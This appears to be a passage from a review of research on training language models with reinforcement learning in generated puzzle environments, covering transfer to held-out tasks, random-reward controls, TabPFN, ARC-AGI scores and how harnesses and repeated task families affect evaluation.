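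The algorithm compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem, so it gets no signal from a problem when every attempt fails. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A network with random weights would almost never write a valid Sudoku grid, but a pretrained model may do so often enough to improve.

Researchers can hold a puzzle family out of reinforcement learning, but they usually can't exclude it from the web text used in pre-training. Even if the test problems are newly generated, so that the model can't recall their answers, it may still recall a method for solving them.

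RLVE adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately. Training starts at level 0, and the top level rises by one whenever the model solves at least 90% of the problems at that level. The generator draws from the four highest levels reached. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 gave worse results, although it covered all of those levels. XLand's agents also benefited when their training tasks were similarly selected to be at the edge of their ability.

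### More environments in RLVE

Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 environments by hand, drawing on programming contests, mathematics, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. They held out 50 at random and generated 50 problems from each, at difficulty levels 0 to 4. From the rest they formed four nested training sets:

- 1 environment: multiplication;
- 4 environments: multiplication, division, sorting and a game based on Euclid's algorithm;
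- 16 environments: these four and twelve others, including finding the shortest path through a graph;
- 256 environments: these sixteen and 240 others, including Sudoku and Minesweeper.

They trained four models on each set under the same conditions. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had only been pre-trained, while R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had also been trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B-v2 had already been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four models' accuracy on the held-out environments improved consistently as the training set grew, although the size of the gains is uncertain because the test had only 50 environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the benefit came from training on more kinds of problem.

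The held-out environments are new families, but some have close relatives in the largest training set, as their names show.

| Held-out environment | Relative among the 256 training environments |
|---|---|
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |
| SubgraphIsomorphism | GraphIsomorphism |
| MinimumSpanningTree | MinimumSpanningTreeCounting |

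None of the relatives in the right-hand column is in the set of 16, so going from 16 environments to 256 made the training tasks more varied and also added some that resemble the test tasks. The regression experiments showed that these two changes have separate effects. Other held-out environments, such as JugPuzzle and FactorialTrailingZeroCount, have no obvious relative. It would be useful to score these separately, because overlap would be a much weaker explanation if accuracy on them also rose with the number of training environments.

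Zeng and colleagues also trained ProRL-1.5B-v2 on all 400 environments and tested it on six outside benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logical reasoning. Its average score rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 hours of computation on H100 chips. Continuing the model's original training took 3,600 hours and raised the average by only 0.49 points.

The comparison favours RLVE somewhat, because the model had already trained for over 20,000 hours on the original set of about 136,000 problems and had largely stopped improving, so other new data might also have helped. A second comparison partly addresses this by starting from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had no earlier reinforcement learning on reasoning. With the same number of steps, RLVE beat training on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, by about 2 points. Its advantage was clearest on programming and logic,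 which DeepMath-103K does not target, while results on the AIME mathematics competition were similar.

### Composing environments

RLVE's developers had to write every environment by hand. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACES, a method that automatically joins existing environments when the output of one has the right type to be the input of the next. For example, it can combine an environment that filters a list with one that sorts a list to produce the task "drop every number below ten, then sort the rest".

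RACES turns combinations into problems in four ways:

- Sequential problems ask for the result of every step in a chain. The reward is the fraction of steps completed before the first error.
- Parallel problems put several unrelated tasks in one prompt.
- Sort problems give the starting value, the final value and the steps in random order, and ask for an order that works.
- Select problems also add steps that don't belong.

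Xiang and colleagues compared RACES with training on the same 300 environments separately. The scores are averages over outside benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, logic puzzles, instruction following and long documents.

| Starting model | Before training | Separate environments | RACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

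With only 50 environments, RACES brought the smallest model to 50.8, compared with 50.4 for 300 separate environments. Increasing the number of separate environments from 50 to 300 added just 0.2 points. RLVE found that the number of environments had a much larger effect, but it measured this on held-out puzzles, which are closer to the training tasks than these benchmarks are.

Part of the advantage of RACES may come from extra computation, because both methods used the same number of training problems but one RACES problem can contain up to 12 smaller ones. A comparison with equal computation would help test this. RACES prompts are also long and make several demands at once, so the model may have partly learned to handle such prompts. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B are consistent with this, since two of its largest gains were 4.0 points on instruction following and 3.5 on long documents.

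The results also leave open whether the models learned to combine rules in general. The networks that Willkomm and colleagues tested on invented grammars failed on chains whose parts they could solve. RACES trains models on chains and lets them write down intermediate results, but the benchmarks do not test held-out chains or compare a model's accuracy on a chain with its accuracy on the parts. The length of the training chains barely changed the benchmark scores, which stayed between 50.7 and 51.2 for chains of two to six steps.

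Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, varied the number of environments while keeping the number of problems the same. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 problems in which it had to write a program from examples. They trained another on 5,000 problems of this kind and 5,000 from each of three other environments, in which it had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or find an input that makes a program fail a test.

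Training on the mixture led to better results on mathematics benchmarks than training on a single environment. On programming problems, it was slightly worse when the model had one attempt but better when it had ten. The mathematics tests are quite different from the training tasks, so the improvement on them is useful evidence that variety in training helps. But the study compared only one environment with four, all involving code, and the result might depend on which three were added. It also did not test on held-out environments.

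### Transfer between domains

A stricter test is to train a model on one domain and test it on another. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide over 100 task generators in categories such as algebra, algorithms, logic and games. They first measured transfer within a category, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks and testing it on another. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra and 7.4 in algorithms, but in games it rose only from zero to 3.3%.

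Some gains across categories were larger. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%, and training on games raised accuracy on algebra to 45.6%. Other results were flat or negative. Training on either algebra or games lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of grid puzzles, by about 2 points, and training on logic lowered accuracy on games by 0.8 points.

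Training on games helps a lot with algebra and hardly at all with other games, which is suspicious. The most natural explanation is that the model already knew some algebra and that training on almost anything made it use this knowledge better. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern more clearly in *When Domains Interact*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

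| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Puzzle test | Logic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 76.6 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 26.7 | 12.8 |

Mathematics scores rose by about 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on. Training on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars helped almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Accuracy on those logic puzzles reached 97.7% after training on them but at most 32.9% after training on anything else. The pattern was the same for the other puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 had seen plenty of mathematics in pre-training but few such puzzles. If so, the gains across domains depend more on what the model already knows about the test domain than on what the training domain teaches.

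The puzzle set contains 36 types of task, so narrow training can't fully explain the weak transfer from puzzles to logic. However, its 5,000 problems amount to only about 140 per type, and RLVE's larger collection might have helped more.

Training on a single environment can make a model worse at others. *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trained models on image puzzles in which they had to reassemble a picture, fit a missing patch or detect a rotation. Training on one type improved performance on that type but not on the others, and sometimes made the others worse. Training on a mixture improved all three, but this does not show transfer to unseen puzzles because the model had practised every type. *Gym-V* (2026), which provides 179 visual environments, reports that broad training transfers better than narrow training, which can reduce performance elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found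 that reinforcement learning on one domain often made language-model agents worse in unseen domains.

### Learning the answer format

A model that solves a problem but presents its answer in the wrong form gets no credit, so better formatting can look like better reasoning. During training in Reasoning Gym, a correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 and correct formatting earned 0.2. Total reward rose sharply at first, which Stojanovski and colleagues attribute partly to formatting. Their test scores count only correct answers, but formatting can still affect those scores because a checker has to find an answer before it can mark it correct.

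The prompt format can distort the starting score too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation. Their starting scores therefore probably understated their ability, and some of the later gain may only have reversed the drop caused by the template.

Formatting is a less convincing explanation for RLVE's results with ProRL-1.5B-v2, because earlier training had given that model ample practice in presenting checkable answers. But the held-out puzzles require many kinds of answer, from single numbers to whole grids, and a model trained only on multiplication practises just one.

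### Training with uninformative rewards

A more direct control replaces the checker with random rewards. These carry no information about which answers are right, so such information can't explain any improvement. In the best-known result, recounted in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

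Memorised test questions may be part of the reason. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Other possible explanations are that the algorithm's limits on each update favour habits the model already has, or that a strong model is often right by default. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the studies used different training data, learning rates and answer lengths, so their results are hard to compare.

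In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could improve performance on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pre-training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Once pre-training had switched to a more selective mixture of high-quality and task-focused text, random rewards could also produce large gains.

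To separate the effect of the model from that of its training data, they trained two versions on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the first stage of pre-training and the other from shortly after the pre-training text changed. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. What a model has already learned therefore affects how much it improves, even when the training signal is identical.

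Another experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from nonsense questions and random rewards, so the training must have made existing skills easier to use. The typical effect is much smaller than in the best run, and choosing that run requires knowing the correct answers.

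Models with the same starting score can gain very different amounts in this way. Two OLMo-2 versions both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. A low score before puzzle training is therefore weak evidence that a model lacked the skill.

These findings matter for RLVE and RACES because all their models come from the Qwen family or learned from Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved when training rewarded wrong answers, while Llama and OLMo did not. In a small comparison between families in Reasoning Gym, training on generated mathematics tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points but Llama-3.2-3B's by only 1.1, little more than the standard error of 0.7 on each of the Llama model's scores.

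Random rewards can't easily explain why 256 RLVE environments worked better than one, or why RACES beat separate environments, because each comparison used the same models on both sides. But random rewards could explain much of the improvement over the starting model. Running RLVE with random rewards on the same 256 environments would show how much of the gain depends on the checker, and repeating this with Llama or OLMo would show whether the result holds beyond Qwen.

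### New skills or better use of old ones

Another approach gives the starting model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compares their pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the starting model catches up at large k, training has mainly raised the probability of solutions that the starting model could already produce. If the gap remains, the trained model may have learned something new, but even a large k can't prove this, because 512 attempts would usually miss a solution that the starting model writes once in 10,000.

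Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on four kinds of logic puzzle and tested it on difficult mathematics, with no mathematics problems in the additional training. Its pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard rose as follows:

- 16% before puzzle training;
- 23% after imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions;
- 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles;
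- 36% when the reinforcement learning also rewarded unusual correct solutions.

This is some of the best evidence for transfer from puzzles to mathematics, particularly because the model is not from the Qwen family. The first gain is harder to attribute to puzzles alone, because the stronger model's solutions also demonstrate how to reason at length. The model's mathematics answers contained about 3 distinguishable reasoning steps before training and about 20 after imitation, including checks and tentative guesses.

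Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened the chains of calculating and checking but cut tentative guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus for unusual solutions restored much of both. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to better search and checking with mathematical knowledge the model already had. A general habit of checking its work may still be a new skill for the model, even if it learned no new mathematics.

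*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) shows that what reinforcement learning achieves can depend on what the model learned beforehand. When a model had already learned the component skills separately, reinforcement learning produced combinations that the starting model did not match even with up to 512 attempts. For a model that had instead learned to imitate complete solutions, reinforcement learning only improved reliability, and the starting model caught up by 32 attempts. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also found new combinations in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models handled more numbers than in training and unfamiliar arrangements of operations, but remained weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right.

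A model can also stop using a relevant skill it has. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a function's code and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 3 could come from 3 or 8. They trained the model on 18 functions and tested it on six others.

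On new functions with familiar lengths and two requested answers, the model got about 90% right and usually worked backwards from the code. It scored above 80% when the problem asked for three to six answers. It scored only 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length, which never happened in training. On these, it often guessed whole inputs instead of working backwards, frequently until it ran out of space. A language model classified the written reasoning, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the drop in accuracy does not depend on that classification.

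Pang and Wang then added functions with exactly one input for each output. These problems look less like the test, which asks for several answers, but they reward working backwards more reliably. Adding them left accuracy on familiar lengths almost unchanged, nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on the harder problems, and greatly improved its accuracy there. A new task family can therefore improve accuracy on problems far from training by changing which method the model tends to use, and accuracy on problems close to training would not show the change.

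## Tests on outside tasks: real data tables and hidden puzzle sets

The programmers who wrote RLVE's training puzzles also wrote its held-out puzzles. In most of the tests described so far, one source likewise supplies all the tasks, and the researchers hold some back. Such a test can't show whether a network relies on a convention that every task follows. For example, MLC's generator never gave a colour word two colours, so no held-out set of its grammars could have exposed the network's habit of giving each colour word only one. Someone who writes tasks without looking at the generator will probably break a few of its conventions.

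The Bayesian theory gives another reason to use outside tests. Its guarantees are strongest for tasks drawn from the training generator and weak or absent for other tasks, so researchers can learn something from success on an outside task that the theorems don't establish. But researchers can't compute the prior weight of a task that someone else made, or list everything it shares with the training tasks, so both success and failure are harder to explain. A test also stops being independent once developers adjust their training to do well on it, which is a good reason to keep the test tasks hidden.

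### From synthetic tables to real ones

The best-developed example is TabPFN, a family of transformers from the company Prior Labs that predict missing values in one column of a data table. A hospital's table, for example, might have a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure and diagnosis. TabPFN takes the patients with known diagnoses as support examples and predicts the diagnoses of new patients with its weights frozen. Gradient-boosted trees, the usual method for such data, require fitting a new model to every table.

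*TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the version that Prior Labs released in May 2026. Its training tables are all synthetic, and the generator makes each one in five steps:

1. It draws the number of rows and columns and other settings.
2. It draws a graph of variables joined by arrows, with no loops. An arrow means that one variable helps to determine another.
3. It gives random values to the variables with no incoming arrows, then calculates the others in order, using a variety of formulas and some added noise.
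4. It picks some variables as the visible columns and one as the column to predict.
5. It applies some final processing to the table.

For example, the generator might make A random, set B to 2A plus noise, and set C to "yes" whenever A + B exceeds 3. If the network receives only B and has to predict C, it must learn from the labelled rows that a large B usually goes with "yes". The next table has different variables and formulas. Training on many such tables moves the network's predictions towards those of the Bayesian mixture over everything the generator can produce. TabPFN-3 trained on more than 8 trillion tokens of such synthetic data.

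The main test is TabArena, a collection of 51 real datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) explains that TabArena fixes in advance which rows each method may learn from, so every method gets the same data. TabPFN-3 won at least 80% of its comparisons with each of three tree methods (CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost), although their settings had been tuned for each dataset. It also won 56% of its comparisons with AutoGluon, a system that takes four hours to tune and combine many models, including an older TabPFN. On TALENT, a larger collection, TabPFN-3 ranked first across 274 datasets.

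TALENT originally had 300 datasets. The comparison leaves out 26 that developers had used while building earlier models of this kind. This matters because, although the model was trained only on synthetic tables, the people who designed the generator had seen real ones and could carry information from them into it. For instance, Prior Labs found that the previous version struggled with rapid oscillations, and it changed the generator to include better ones.

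#### Size limits and weak spots

The first TabPFN was competitive only on tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The second version raised these limits to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and TabPFN-2.5 raised them to 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. TabPFN-3's row limit depends on the number of columns. Prior Labs vouches for it on tables of up to a million rows with 200 columns, 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 columns. The model can distinguish at most 160 classes.

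Its results are less impressive in several conditions:

- On very wide tables, it can fall slightly behind an older version. Prior Labs tested six datasets, mostly biomedical, with 102 to 322 rows and between 1,117 and 22,215 columns. TabPFN-3 averages several runs, each of which reads at most 200 columns by default, so it can miss informative ones unless it makes many runs.
- On databases made of several linked tables, RelGNN, a network trained separately on each database, does better, especially at classification.
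- On time series, a version with extra training on synthetic series came second in average skill among the models in a 100-task benchmark, behind Chronos-2, which trained on real data. By the share of comparisons won, it came fourth.
- On one benchmark for estimating the effect of an intervention, it did slightly worse than TabPFN-2.5, though it did better on another.

When a table has more than 100,000 rows and more columns than TabPFN-3 can use, the surrounding software also fits a small tree model to choose the most useful columns. Some of the learning about these tables therefore happens outside the frozen network.

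#### How close the synthetic tables come to real ones

If the synthetic tables closely resembled the benchmark tables, the benchmarks would be little more than a held-out slice of the training distribution. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, measured the resemblance for four models similar to TabPFN. They left out TabPFN itself because Prior Labs has not released its training code. They described every table by 21 numbers, such as the share of missing cells and the imbalance between classes, and drew 1,024 synthetic tables from each generator. They counted a real table as covered if it was closer to some synthetic table than that synthetic table was to its own fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour.

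The generator for the model TabICLv2 covered the most, at 57.9% of TabArena's classification datasets. A reconstruction of the generator for another model, TabSwift, covered none. Models with better coverage also tended to predict better, but mostly because TabICLv2 ranked first on both measures. TabICLv2 also differs from the other models in architecture and training. The correlation mostly disappeared when Zhao and colleagues removed each model's average coverage.

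By this measure, about two-fifths of the real classification tables have no close synthetic match, even from the broadest of the four generators. TabICLv2 was still the best predictor of the four, so it probably does more than find the nearest training table. But the measure is crude, because the 21 numbers omit features such as the shape of the boundary between classes. A table that looks unusual may therefore require a familiar kind of prediction.

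TabPFN shows that a network trained only on invented tasks can transfer to real ones with frozen weights, and beat methods that train afresh on each task. The task generator had to be broad, and Prior Labs needed several versions to make it broad enough. This success is not evidence that a network could handle the chains of grammar rules that MLC failed on, because predicting values in a table differs from solving a symbolic puzzle. It rarely requires a chain of exact operations, a nearly correct prediction usually scores almost as well as a correct one, and real data contain noise that no method can predict.

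### The ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle sets that François Chollet began in 2019, uses puzzles with exact rules. Case and Danger describe the format in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after", and has to infer the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. The generated tasks in *Compositional-ARC* use grids modelled on these. The second ARC set, ARC-AGI-2 (2025), dropped the puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and its puzzles usually combine two or more rules. People can solve all of them without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the contest built around the puzzles.

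The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its contest's test puzzles secret, and teams submit software that has to run offline. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen's entry had scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 test set and that four teams had passed the 85% target (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same score.

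Keeping the puzzles secret prevents systems from memorising the answers, but the puzzles aren't entirely unfamiliar, because the same organisation publishes others for practice. For a team that trains on those, the hidden set is close to a held-out slice of the training source. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that every concept in the first set's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. Teams can also add to the published puzzles, and the 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic ones. The hidden puzzles are a demanding test because their rules are new, but those rules are built from familiar ideas, so the puzzles are less of an outside test for these systems than hospital records are for TabPFN.

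### What changes when a system meets a new puzzle

An ARC score measures zero-shot transfer only if the policy's weights stay frozen during testing, but many of the best-known systems update their weights. The contest allows this because each test puzzle comes with solved examples, and only the final answer is secret.

Vakde's system relies entirely on training at test time. It is a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains on the published training puzzles and the examples in the evaluation puzzles. Each training sequence contains a single pair of grids and a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle. For a new puzzle, that list would mean nothing until training adjusted it, so with frozen weights the network could not begin to solve a puzzle it had not trained on.

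The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the contest's 2025 paper award, has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises both a draft answer and an internal state. Vakde's transformer matches its score on the first set, and Vakde groups the two together as systems that train at test time. Another prize-winner, CompressARC, has no earlier training and learns each puzzle from scratch. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, then trained it further on the test puzzles' examples. These are real achievements in learning from very little data, but the credit belongs to the training procedure, because the weights change while the system works on a puzzle.

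Other systems search for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Case and Danger's AlexNot does this without a neural network. The more successful version uses a language model to write the programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such entry, in which several copies of an open-weight model write and test programs separately, and another step inspects and revises their solutions.

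Checking programs against the solved examples can give a weak policy a high score. If a network writes the right program in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will write that program at least once in 200 attempts about 98% of the time. The solved examples can then eliminate most of the wrong programs. Woydt and colleagues had argued that networks need this ability to test and correct the rules they infer. But the final score measures the network, the search and the checker together, and the network's first answer might be far worse.

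| System | What changes on a new puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | Weights | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Weights | About 45% | About 8% |
| CompressARC | Weights | 20–34% | About 4% |
| NVARC | Weights | – | 24.03% |
| AlexNot | The program | – | 13.33% |
| Frieder's entry | The programs and the model's input | – | 87.22% |

ARC Prize reports the figures for the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC. The percentages are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of puzzles. For example, AlexNot's score is on published puzzles, while Frieder's is from the contest leaderboard. Approaches can score higher together than either does alone, and AlexNot and NVARC combined reached 31.53% on that leaderboard.

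Faisal does not explain how Chen's winning system works, but attributes the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time. The 91.25% is therefore strong evidence that software can solve these puzzles, but weak evidence about what a frozen network can do unaided. The same caution applies to the 35.69% that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That score would be remarkable for such a small network if its weights were frozen, but if the model trained on the test puzzles, the score should be grouped with the Tiny Recursive Model's.

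### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

The most direct evidence about frozen networks comes from ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026. It replaces the grid pairs with small games. At each step the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules, goal or solved examples. The player has to experiment to find out how the world works, like an agent in XLand 2.0, and must also discover the goal. Each game has several levels, and what the player learns on one helps on the next.

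The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline, and later levels count for more. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. A player who finishes every level but wastes many actions therefore scores poorly.

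ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same hidden games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each board to the model, carries out its chosen action and controls what the model can see of its own past.

The Standard harness keeps a plain-text record of earlier boards and the model's visible replies. It discards the model's private reasoning before each reply, and drops the oldest turns once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, so it prompts the model to repeat any information it may need later. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the model company's own conversation format, which preserves the private reasoning between turns and replaces old turns with a summary.

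Astra's two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort: 62.7% at maximum and 99.9% at the lower "high" setting. Comparing the harnesses at equal effort is fairer and makes the effect clearer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Extra effort makes almost no difference to the score with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, going from medium to maximum effort raises the score by 24 points, presumably in part because the model has to keep rederiving what it had already worked out.

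#### Why the record matters so much

The harness determines what input the policy receives, but does not change the policy itself. Suppose a player discovers on the first level that stepping on a blue tile opens a distant door. If the turns that showed this are no longer in the input by the fifth level, and no note mentions it, the player has to use extra actions to rediscover it.

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this with short artificial episodes in which a small OpenAI model needed a fact from much earlier. With its full history, the model always answered correctly. When the harness dropped old turns but let the model look the fact up again, it got 200 out of 200. When it could not look the fact up, it got 15 out of 200 (7.5%), about what guessing would achieve. Adding the Standard harness's invitation to take notes raised the score only to 28.5%.

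Lencevicius then ran another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the harness one feature at a time.

| What the harness does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites notes (close to Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Summarises old turns, keeps private reasoning, no invitation (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

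Summarising instead of deleting closed most of the gap, even without the private reasoning. Lencevicius admits that the exact shares are uncertain. Each figure rests on one counted run per game, and two runs of one game with the same harness scored 58 and 18. The games were also chosen because the published gap on them was large. Astra may depend on its private reasoning to a different degree. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. After every move, the Standard harness would discard any of this that appeared only in the private reasoning.

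#### What each score shows about the network

The 99.9% result shows that Astra can work out hidden games and play them efficiently with frozen weights, provided it keeps a good record of its experience. The Provider Adapter supplies no knowledge of the games, so the skill must come from the network. For this kind of game, the result is much better evidence that a frozen policy can infer new rules and goals than the lower figure is.

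The 62.7% is the same policy's score when old turns are deleted and it can't see its earlier reasoning. The score also depends on how well the model writes notes to itself, which is a different skill from inferring rules. Deleting old turns is as much a design choice as summarising them, so the lower score isn't a truer measure of the network's ability. It also doesn't show that the model lacks some skill, since the model demonstrated that skill once it could see its own reasoning.

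The argument is harder to apply to software that gives the model a method for solving the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that keeping the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and summarising old turns raised its score on the published games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model reached 85.1% in a harness with instructions to write a working program of each game, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. The model reached 95.35% with Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues built on a similar idea, although games with low scores were rerun at higher effort and the better result was kept.

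None of these harnesses changed the weights, but the last two supply a method, so the network deserves less credit for finding one. Chollet made a similar distinction in a reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The published games are also a weaker test of such harnesses than the hidden ones, because developers can watch their software play the published games and refine it.

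The setup can also affect which model scores highest. According to Faisal, in the December results GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter but 70.3% with the Standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness. The Standard harness tests every company's models under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others.

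GPT-6 Astra's result shows transfer to games the model had probably never played, but neither of its scores measures how much those games differed from its training. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on. The foundation designed the hidden games along with the 25 published ones, which had been available for about five months when it reported the result, and developers can train models on published games or imitations of them. Testing a company's model over the internet also means sending the hidden games to that company's servers, so the foundation calls this set "semi-private" and reserves its fully private sets for contest entries that run offline.

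## Judging a held-out score and a network's own confidence

A model can solve thousands of new puzzles without providing much evidence that it can handle new kinds of puzzle. RLVE's transfer test has 2,500 problems, but they come from only 50 held-out environments. If a model can't solve skyscraper puzzles, a relative of Sudoku, its failures on 50 of them mostly reveal the same weakness. Claims about new task families should therefore be judged by how many families were tested rather than how many problems. A network's own uncertainty could in principle warn of failures that a test missed, but it is least dependable on tasks unlike those in training.

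### How much evidence a test contains

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such repetition with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+\rho(n-1)$$

Here n is the number of problems per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. ρ is 0 if the family makes no difference to whether the model succeeds, and 1 if the model solves either all or none of the problems in each family. Dividing the total number of problems by the design effect gives the number of independent problems that would be equally informative.

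Suppose ρ is 0.3 in RLVE's test. The design effect is then 1 + 0.3 × 49 = 15.7, so the 2,500 problems are equivalent to about 159 independent ones. For a model that scores 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 2 points if all 2,500 problems were independent.

The 0.3 is an assumption, but real tests have similar values. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For two reading tests with several questions per passage, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05, which imply a ρ of roughly 0.1 and 0.5. RLVE's margin would be about 5 points with a ρ of 0.1 and about 10 points with a ρ of 0.5.

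Adding problems to the same families barely helps, as these calculations with ρ = 0.3 show.

| Families | Problems per family | Equivalent independent problems | Margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 135 | 8.4 points |
| 50 | 50 | 159 | 7.8 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 166 | 7.6 points |
| 250 | 10 | 676 | 3.8 points |

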